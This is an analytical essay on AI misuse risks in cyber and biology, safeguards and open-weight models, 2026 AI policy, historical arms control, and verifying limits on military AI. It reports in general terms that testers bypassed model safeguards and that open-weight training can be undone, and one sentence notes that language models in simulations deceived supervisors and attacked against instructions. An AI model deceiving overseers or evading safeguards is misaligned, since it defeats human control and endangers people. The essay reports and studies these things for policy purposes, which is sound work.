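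A written plan still has to be carried out in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks like those involved in recreating a virus. Half worked with AI models and half with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of the people with models (about four) finished the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the others (about five). The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' combined estimate was that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data are consistent with anything from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

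The models of 2025 were much better at helping novices write a plan than at helping them carry it out, which an attacker would have to do. But newer models are considerably more capable, and a trained biologist who lacks one speciality might gain more from their help than a beginner who struggles to keep cells alive.

### Safeguards in layers

Developers protect a model in layers, so that one can catch what another misses. The last column of the table applies to open-weight models.

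| Safeguard | What it stops | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Plain requests for help with an attack or a weapon | Users can often undo the training |
| Input and output filters | Dangerous questions and answers that the model itself lets through | Users can run the model without them |
| Account checks and monitoring | Anonymous users, and customers whose behaviour becomes suspicious | The developer has no accounts to check |
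| Staged release | Use by attackers while defenders prepare | The head start ends for good |

Refusing requests takes few resources, but a model can only assess the request it receives, and a hired security tester and a thief may ask for the same thing. Filters are separate programs that check the questions and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get forbidden weapons information out of a model. Filters cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent but needed about 24 per cent more computing power.

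Filters suit biology better than hacking. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers routinely ask about security flaws, and a filter that blocked them would mostly hinder defence. Account checks therefore matter more in cyber. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Monitoring also caught the 2025 espionage campaign, although Anthropic needed another ten days to map the whole operation, banning accounts as it found them.

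AISI's testers have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have examined, but the time this took rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two tests on biological misuse six months apart. Needing seven hours of an expert's time is a real barrier to an impulsive amateur, but it would do little to hinder a government.

### Why open-weight models limit all of this

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that it probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model then available, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks, as well as biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.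 On safety, it didn’t*. By 25 June hackers were discussing GLM-5.2 on Russian-language forums, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

A criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download an open-weight model such as GLM instead, so a closed model's safeguards only withhold the skills that no open-weight model has yet. The number of such skills depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones, which better filters can't change.

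Attacks that use open-weight models are also harder to trace, which makes retaliation harder. Anthropic could tie the 2025 campaign to a particular group because the hackers' requests passed through Anthropic's computers. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no supplier would have had logs to study or been able to warn the victims.

There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone, safety researchers can study how it works, and defenders who can't get access to the best closed models can use it.

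### What a delay of six months buys

In its *Open-weight models* list, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cyber, by then Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model six or seven months behind can complete tasks roughly 40 per cent as long as the leading model can.

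AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at advertised prices. An attacker who waits a few months for the cheaper model therefore gets the same skill on such tasks for much less money.

The delay gives defenders time to find flaws with the best closed models and fix them before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. Its value depends mostly on how fast people install the fixes. Suppose a fix exists on the first day, and that half of the machines still without it install it every h months. After a delay of D months, the share of machines still exposed is

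2^(−D/h).

| Half of the remaining machines update every | Exposed after 3 months | Exposed after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| Year | 84% | 71% |

A six-month delay is almost enough for a web browser that updates itself, but it is of little use for factory controllers or hospital scanners that someone has to take out of service to update. For the middle row, doubling the delay from three months to six helps exactly as much as getting people to update twice as fast, and a government can do more about update speed. Any time engineers spend finding and writing the fix is subtracted from D.

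Six to seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview falls between early October and early November 2026, so by this estimate the head start it gave defenders is already over. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

The calculation also assumes that attackers don't know about a flaw until they have a model that can find it, but a published fix gives them a strong hint. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users, so attackers could have used the flaws in the meantime. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.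 For flaws like these, the risk depends on the number of days between publishing a fix and installing it, not on the six-month delay.

### Washington's voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it directs security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber skills and to design a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model counts as a powerful one. Companies can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before release. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, and one worry about that draft was that voluntary review could become a licensing system. The final text expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

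Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for 19 days, including from anyone using them for defence, and restored them on 1 July.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected that the government's letter contained no standards and rested on disputed technical facts. Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court at the time. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

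On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July. OpenAI said that this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had reportedly finished its framework in early August but had not published it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI because it is part of a foreign government.

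Conner's description fits the companies' behaviour, because they now wait for permission, but the legal basis is much weaker. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a compulsory scheme without a statute behind it. A proper licence also comes with published criteria, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that nobody has set thresholds for when a company has failed. Cato also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, expects the government to use export controls again on companies that don't cooperate.

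Despite its faults, the episode is evidence that a government can govern access to AI models without a technical solution. Officials could see whether Fable 5 was on sale without inspectors, and the penalty was large enough for the next company to comply without being forced. In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance of detection and the penalty were both high, which is rare in arms control between rivals.

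The same approach doesn't work on weights that are already public, or on a company in China. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left Washington only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models even at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right points. Rules that slow only American closed models could even reduce the head start those models give defenders.

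Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. The delay was short, but it suggests that some Chinese developers accept the idea of a staged release.

### The Paris Call

The most direct international response so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers commit to building shutdown mechanisms into models under their control and, "where appropriate", to supporting independent evaluation. Governments and companies promise to share timely warnings of serious incidents. Governments also promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels.

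The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The press counted six countries and ten companies, among them the Japanese firm Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

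China's absence matters most for misuse. The developers of GLM and DeepSeek aren't on the list, so the declaration doesn't cover the models that limit how much everyone else's safeguards can achieve. Developers "acknowledge the risk" of safeguards being removed from open-weight models and the importance of addressing it, which is weaker than the "commit" used for disclosing what their models can do.

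The Call could still be useful. Sharing warnings quickly doesn't need unanimity, and a company that spots a campaign like the one in 2025 could alert a competitor whose model the same hackers are using. Comparable test results would also help countries without an institute like AISI. But neither the warnings nor the test results would reveal what a hacker is doing with a downloaded model.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

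AI companies usually justify releasing models with strong cyber skills by saying that defenders benefit more. The best evidence for this is Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the team's improved ways of directing them and filtering out false alarms. The effect may reach beyond Firefox, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos appeared.

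There is good reason to expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. A developer who fixes a flaw fixes it for everyone, and an old program has a limited number of serious flaws. Developers also have the source code and can test new code before anyone else sees it. If models eventually find nearly all the flaws that matter, attackers will have fewer to exploit than they did before AI.

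Reaching that point will be difficult, and many organisations are less able than Mozilla to fix their software. Many run old software whose maker has gone out of business, or have no one to install updates. When many flaws are disclosed at once, attackers get hints about how to break into these organisations' systems. The 2025 campaign also made heavy use of stolen passwords, which no browser fix prevents. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI hacking capabilities away from hostile users.

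If that's right, the most useful rules are those that speed up software updates. Governments could require software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, or require hospitals and utilities to install fixes by a deadline. They could also pay for the work where nobody else will. These rules apply to defenders, who are easy to find and mostly willing to comply, and they work whichever model the attacker uses. AI benefits whichever side acts first, and people can speed up updates without any advance in AI.

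The argument fails for biology because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing a browser, so a head start of months helps little. AISI also cautions that its estimate of the gap applies only to cyber skills. Defenders have to rely on obstacles outside the model. For example, companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check the order and the customer, which helps even if the buyer used an open-weight model. But in many countries these checks are still voluntary, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

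## Past arms control: which limits held without reliable checking

States have promised to limit weapons for centuries, often with no way of checking that their rivals were doing the same. The results are the best available evidence on whether a limit on military AI could last without reliable inspections. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed dozens of attempts, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Eight of the best-known cases, brought up to date, look like this:

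| Limit | Could other states check? | Did it hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bombing of cities (1907 rules, 1939 promises) | They could see the damage, but not the intent | No, it collapsed in 1940 | Complicated rules, inaccurate bombs, retaliation |
| Submarines to warn merchant ships (1930, 1936) | Yes, from sinkings and survivors | No, it lasted weeks | Obeying made submarines easy targets |
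| No use of poison gas (1925) | Use, but not stocks | Mostly, in the Second World War | Little to gain, fear of retaliation |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspectors | Mostly, except for a huge Soviet programme | Most states saw little use for the weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes, with inspectors | Mostly, but Syria used gas after joining | Little military value; weak punishment |
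| No blinding lasers (1995) | No inspectors | Yes, so far | Narrow ban, with legal substitutes |
| No anti-personnel landmines (1997) | Members' own reports | Mostly, until neighbours of Russia left | Members gave up mines while they felt safe |
| New START (2010) | Inspectors until 2020, then mainly satellites | Broadly, until it expired in 2026 | Two parties with large, visible arsenals |

Only the biological convention had years of large-scale secret cheating, the kind of failure people usually fear with AI. The other limits mostly broke down in public view, or states openly left them. But the table can't include undiscovered cheating, so the unchecked agreements may have a worse record than it shows.

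### Gas, bombers and submarines

Poison gas is a striking case of restraint without inspection, though the first ban failed. Governments banned gas shells in 1899, but in April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain and France protested, then used gas themselves. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned gas warfare, but it let states keep their stocks, and many governments said they would stop obeying it if an enemy used gas first.

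By the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They hardly used gas in battle, even in a war that destroyed whole cities. Countries that did use gas mostly used it against people who could not retaliate with it. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered prisoners in gas chambers.

Scharre and Lamberth doubt that the 1925 treaty banning gas was decisive. By 1939, armies knew that gas did not win battles. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the dead, and using it again would only have brought retaliation. The limit was also simple. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, while everyone understands "no gas". Governments also kept gas stocks under central control,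 so a junior officer could not start a gas war alone.

None of this helped in 1915, when nobody knew how useful gas would be. Germany was desperate to break the stalemate and afraid that France would use gas first. False American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear. With autonomous weapons, armies today are probably closer to the position of 1915 than to that of 1939.

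Limits on bombing failed in the Second World War, although restraint on the use of gas held. In 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences, but it was more careful with Britain, which could hit back. In August 1940, several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler threatened to wipe out British cities, and the Blitz followed. Neither government had planned this escalation, and each thought it was retaliating.

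Britain knew where the bombs had fallen but couldn't tell whether anyone had meant them to fall there. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target would create the same doubt. More accurate bombers might have kept the limit in place for longer, so better engineering could have helped the agreement without providing a way to verify it.

The rules for submarines failed for a different reason. They required an attacker to warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. Surface warships could do this, but a submarine that surfaced lost its only protection and had no room for the merchant crew. Britain made obeying the rules more dangerous by arming its merchant ships and telling their captains to fire on or ram submarines. Germany wavered for two years under American pressure and abandoned the rules in January 1917. Governments wrote them into treaties again in 1930 and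 1936, but Germany began to drop them within weeks of war breaking out in 1939. The United States, which had condemned German submarine warfare in 1915, ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

A rule requiring drones to keep a live link to their pilots could have the same flaw as the submarine rules, because drones that complied would miss their targets when the link was jammed. The problem is less severe for drones, though, because fibre-optic cables let an army comply and still hit some targets, an option submarine captains did not have.

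### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union was building a vast new weapons programme when it signed, and kept it going into the 1990s. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause until President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

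This is good evidence that an unchecked promise does little to stop a determined cheat, but it doesn't show that the treaty was worthless. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it considered them unreliable and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that gives up a weapon it doesn't want loses less if a rival cheats. But an army that gave up a useful AI system would immediately be at a disadvantage if its enemy kept one.

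Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Fujimoto and Benz identify three obstacles: the number of companies and governments involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the fact that most biological research has peaceful uses. They expect all three to be worse for military AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2022, its members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks under international supervision, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in 2023. Yet Syria used chemical weapons before and after it joined in 2013. International investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal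 of the investigators' mandate. American missile strikes to punish Syria did not end the chemical attacks.

Inspection can work well. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, although weaker predecessors had failed badly. In Syria, however, the problem was weak punishment for violations. The 1925 ban on using poison gas had no inspections, but it restrained Hitler on the battlefield better than the later, inspected ban on chemical weapons restrained Bashar al-Assad, because Hitler's main enemies had gas of their own and Assad's victims did not. Fear of retaliation would probably also do little to protect people attacked with autonomous weapons if their own side had nothing similar.

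### Lasers and landmines

The favorite example of campaigners against autonomous weapons is the ban on blinding lasers, a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments agreed to it before any army had fielded such a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth found that armies had kept to the ban without inspectors, although many could build such lasers.

The ban required armies to give up very little, though. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. The rule isn't entirely logical either, since a soldier may legally kill an enemy whom he may not blind. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that if armies used lasers widely for other purposes and blinded people by accident, deliberate blinding could soon follow. Several armies are now adopting lasers to shoot down drones, so the ban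 may soon become harder to maintain. A comparable AI ban would prohibit something narrow that armies don't much need, and would leave out most of what worries people about autonomous weapons.

Landmines were a much harder case because armies already had millions of them. The 1980 weapons convention tried to keep mines away from towns or inside marked minefields, but many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a full ban at the convention's 1995 conference, which could not adopt one without consensus. So Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and a little over a year later, in 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Members have since destroyed more than 53 million mines. They report on their stocks, but the treaty has no routine inspections.

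The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, but the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war.

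Inspectors would not have prevented these withdrawals. The five governments were worried about a neighbour that had never joined the treaty, and mines are useful to a small army defending a long border. They left openly, with six months' notice, which is less dangerous than cheating in secret, but the treaty still lost the members who most needed mines just when they needed them. Many of the roughly 160 remaining members have no such neighbour.

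A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the weapons convention could follow the same course, quickly attracting most governments and making the weapons less respectable, which has some effect even on states that don't join. In 2014, for example, the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The armies with the most advanced drones would probably stay out, and their neighbours might leave once they felt threatened.

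### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. American officials later reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026, with no successor in place.

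The main limits, then, seem to have roughly held for almost six years without inspectors. Each side could still use satellites to count missile silos and submarines, though not the warheads on each missile, and a few extra warheads would have added little to either arsenal. Earlier inspections probably helped too, because each side already knew a good deal about the other's forces. Rivals who start without inspections would not have that advantage.

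The end of New START also fits a pattern in which two rivals find it hard to keep a limit that a third country is free to ignore. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because of North Korea and Iran. China's missiles made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty less attractive to both Washington and Moscow, although it collapsed because of Russian violations. With AI, the third country need not be a great power, since a cheap drone can carry targeting software.

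### What made limits succeed

Scharre and Lamberth explain the record mainly by weighing a weapon's military value against its horror, and value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but governments have kept them because nothing else does the same job. Japan virtually gave up firearms for about 250 years after 1607, but it had weak neighbours and almost no wars to use them in. Henry VIII restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but reversed the policy when he went to war with France in 1543.

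Horror at a weapon can tip governments toward restraint when the weapon is only moderately useful. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, go further, arguing that fear of catastrophe helped produce nuclear arms control and that fear of autonomous weapons could do the same for AI. Fear can bring governments to negotiate, but Britain and Germany were both terrified of air raids and bombed each other anyway, and fear of French gas made Germany more eager to use its own.

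Besides wanting a limit, states have to be able to keep it. This is easier when the limit is clear and few states need to agree to it. Complete bans have generally done better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, because armies under wartime pressure tend to go beyond the permitted uses. Complicated limits can still work between two states in peacetime, as the nuclear treaties did. States also have to be able to see whether others are complying, but that doesn't always require inspectors. The 1922 Washington treaty on the size of navies had no inspection rules, perhaps because battleships are hard to hide.

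These explanations are persuasive, but they were made in hindsight. It is easy to judge a weapon as having little value once armies have stopped using it, and gas is more useful than its history suggests, since soldiers fight badly in masks. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge this. They also suggest that complete bans on military aircraft or submarines might have succeeded where partial rules failed. That seems optimistic, because even a clear ban needs the agreement of the states that matter. Other governments refused to ban submarines when Russia proposed it in 1899 and again when Britain did in 1921.

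### What the statistics can and cannot establish

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) studies compliance in wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Its dataset, which Morrow and Jo (2006) describe, rates how each side treated each enemy on nine subjects, including gas, bombing, prisoners and civilians. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to compliance by other governments. When both sides had ratified, each was more likely to match the other's conduct, whether good or bad.

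Morrow's evidence partly contradicts Scharre and Lamberth, who conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. They point out that states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, such as American and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons. Morrow's evidence is broader than theirs, so between democracies a treaty is probably worth more than a declaration. Morrow and Jo think treaties also help by making clear what counts as a violation. But it would be unwise to expect a signature alone to restrain Russia or China.

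Morrow also found that states complied less where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules. States complied well with limits on gas but poorly with protections for civilians. This suggests that a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which a few senior people control, is more likely to hold than a rule that any drone crew could break by changing a setting.

Morrow (2009), in the draft book *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, uses a model to argue that restraint is hardest to sustain when one side is about to win, because that side no longer needs to fear retaliation. So armies close to victory, as well as desperate ones, may feel pressure to switch off human control.

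The data have weaknesses. Armies hide atrocities, and some wars left few records. Each rating covers a whole war, so the ratings can't show who broke a rule first. Where specialist sources reported no use of chemical weapons, the researchers assumed nobody had used them.

Another study, *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, examined 22 agreements between rivals since the First World War and rated 13 as successful, five as partly successful and four as failures. Among agreements that involved great-power rivals and gave no outside body a significant role, none of the four that capped national forces without demilitarising territory was a full success. The four that demilitarised particular places without capping national forces, including the Åland Islands in the Baltic and Spitsbergen in the Arctic, all succeeded. A limit on where autonomous weapons may operate might therefore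 last longer than a limit on how many a country may own. However, the sample is small and some ratings are debatable. For example, the 2008 peace plan for Georgia counts as a full success, although Russian troops are still in the country's breakaway regions.

The best-studied treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the most careful study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) matched members with similar non-members and estimated the chance of pursuing a nuclear weapon in a given year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

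Compliance rates can overstate a treaty's effect because states choose which treaties to join. In an invented example, 80 of 100 states have no interest in a certain weapon and 20 intend to build it. All 80 sign a ban, along with four of the 20, who cheat. About 95 per cent of the ban's members comply, but the ban has not changed any state's behaviour. Real treaties can look successful for the same reason, especially unchecked ones, because states rarely accept an unchecked treaty on a weapon they badly want.

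Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each state was to join. A government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it, so the correction can't be perfect, but CSIS notes that any hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The study is fairly good evidence that a treaty can restrain states, but weaker evidence about unchecked treaties, because the NPT comes with inspectors and the threat of sanctions.

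### How far the parallel with AI goes

Most successful limits applied to weapons that few people wanted for anything else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and argues that AI is extremely valuable to both armies and businesses, so the military and commercial motives reinforce each other. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead its development, that software needs much less physical infrastructure than a nuclear arsenal, and that it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Training the most advanced models requires enormous data centres, but a drone can run targeting software on a small onboard computer, and an army can copy that software thousands of times at almost no cost. Ukraine and Russia already use some of this software, so a ban would require them to give up something their soldiers depend on.

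These are strong reasons to doubt that states will limit military AI as a whole, and Scharre and Lamberth think a pledge of "no AI" would be as hopeless as a pledge of "no industrialisation" in the nineteenth century. But states can ban one military use of a technology without banning the technology, as they did with gas and chemistry. Expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body and cause worse wounds, are cheap, effective and easy to buy. Private companies make them, and hunters and police forces use them routinely. Most armies have still kept them off the battlefield since the ban of 1899, without any inspectors, so widespread civilian use doesn't rule out a limit on one military use. Violations of the bullet ban are easier to detect than violations of many AI rules would be, because a surgeon can often recognise the wound.

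Judged by this record, a promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons looks the most likely to last. Only nine states have to keep it, senior officials control the weapons, and the gain from breaking it is doubtful. These states could not easily check whether their rivals were keeping it, but they have less reason to cheat than with most weapons.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would draw a fairly clear line, and many people find such weapons horrifying. It would probably fare like the landmine treaty, with wide support among states that feel safe and much less among those facing an invasion. A rule that a person must approve every strike, even when jamming has cut the link to the weapon, looks most like the submarine rules. It would be most likely to hold where armies have another way to hit the target or lose little by obeying it.

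## Whether compliance with limits on military AI could be checked

In the late 1980s, American inspectors had to tell two types of Soviet missile apart while they were sealed in canisters. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads. It allowed the SS-25, which carried one warhead and had a range of about 10,500 kilometres, too long for the treaty to cover. The Soviet Union was turning some of its SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister could hide an SS-20.

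FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an official history, describes the solution. The Soviet Union let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming out of a canister, which formed a different pattern for three warheads than for one. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each kind, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them on the spot. At later inspections, a missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. Otherwise the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened regardless of its reading.

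The method suited both sides because the inspectors learned how many warheads a missile carried and little else, and the random opening made it risky to try to fool the detector. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors later used the same equipment under the START and New START treaties to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

### A difference that exists only in software

A treaty might require every drone to get a person's approval before it attacks. An inspector could take a drone apart and still not know whether it complied, because the camera, motors and computer can be the same whether or not the software waits for approval. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, judged it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode. Even clearly written code is hard to interpret, and an owner who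 wanted to hide such a mode could obscure or encrypt the code.

Even if an inspector could understand every line of a system's code, the owner could change the software after the inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the software update problem. A state could also cheat on missiles after an inspection, but it would have to move nuclear warheads around a base that satellites watch. An army could update thousands of drones overnight, and it has legitimate reasons to do so often, such as to counter a new kind of jamming.

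Fujimoto and Benz considered whether interpretability research, which tries to break a trained neural network down into parts that people can understand, could provide a substitute for the neutron count. They concluded that its methods can't yet produce evidence that AI experts generally would accept as conclusive. They also warn that a government could sincerely promise restraint and its own system might not comply, a problem that nuclear inspectors never had. In simulations, language models have deceived their supervisors and launched attacks against instructions.

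A much broader ban would be easier to check. Gubrud and Altmann thought inspectors could readily verify a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, since most of them have no room for a crew. But few armies would accept that ban after seeing what drones have done in Ukraine.

Harack and colleagues examined four ways for a state to show that its weapons follow a narrower rule:

| What the owner would show | How it could fail | Readiness |
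|---|---|---|
| The onboard computer cannot fire the weapon | A computer elsewhere sends the order to fire | Technically possible, but reveals the weapon's design |
| The onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy | The owner fits a better one later | Technically possible, but reveals the weapon's design |
| The weapon carries approved software | The owner installs other software | Speculative, perhaps several years of work |
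| A person ordered each attack | Records are staged or missing | Existing technology, but only a proposal |

Cutting the computer off from the trigger would suit an aircraft that fires missiles but not a small drone that explodes on impact, because the computer that steers the drone also carries out the attack. An enemy could check a limit on computing power by examining captured drones, as Ukraine's intelligence service did with the Russian V2U. However, a modest computer is already enough for last-mile guidance, and a limit strict enough to rule out autonomy might rule out this guidance too.

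Harack and colleagues rated the chance of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. The main obstacle is again that inspectors would learn too much about a weapon's design.

### Sealed engagement records

Physicists Gubrud and Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a way around the software problem. A state would prove that a person ordered each attack, rather than prove what the weapon can do.

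The proposal relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A crude version would add up all the numbers in the file and keep the last two digits, so changing one number would usually change the code. Real hash functions scramble the file so thoroughly that nobody can work back from the code to the contents or, in practice, find a second file with the same code. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any length into a code of 32 bytes. The system would work like this:

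1. A pilot selects a target and orders the attack. The control console saves the moments up to and including the order: the video the pilot saw, a view of the pilot's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the pilot and the responsible commander.
2. A device attached to the console calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its design would be public. The army keeps the record itself.
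3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation visit from time to time, check that the boxes work and copy the stored hashes.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for its record, calculate the hash again and compare it with their copy.

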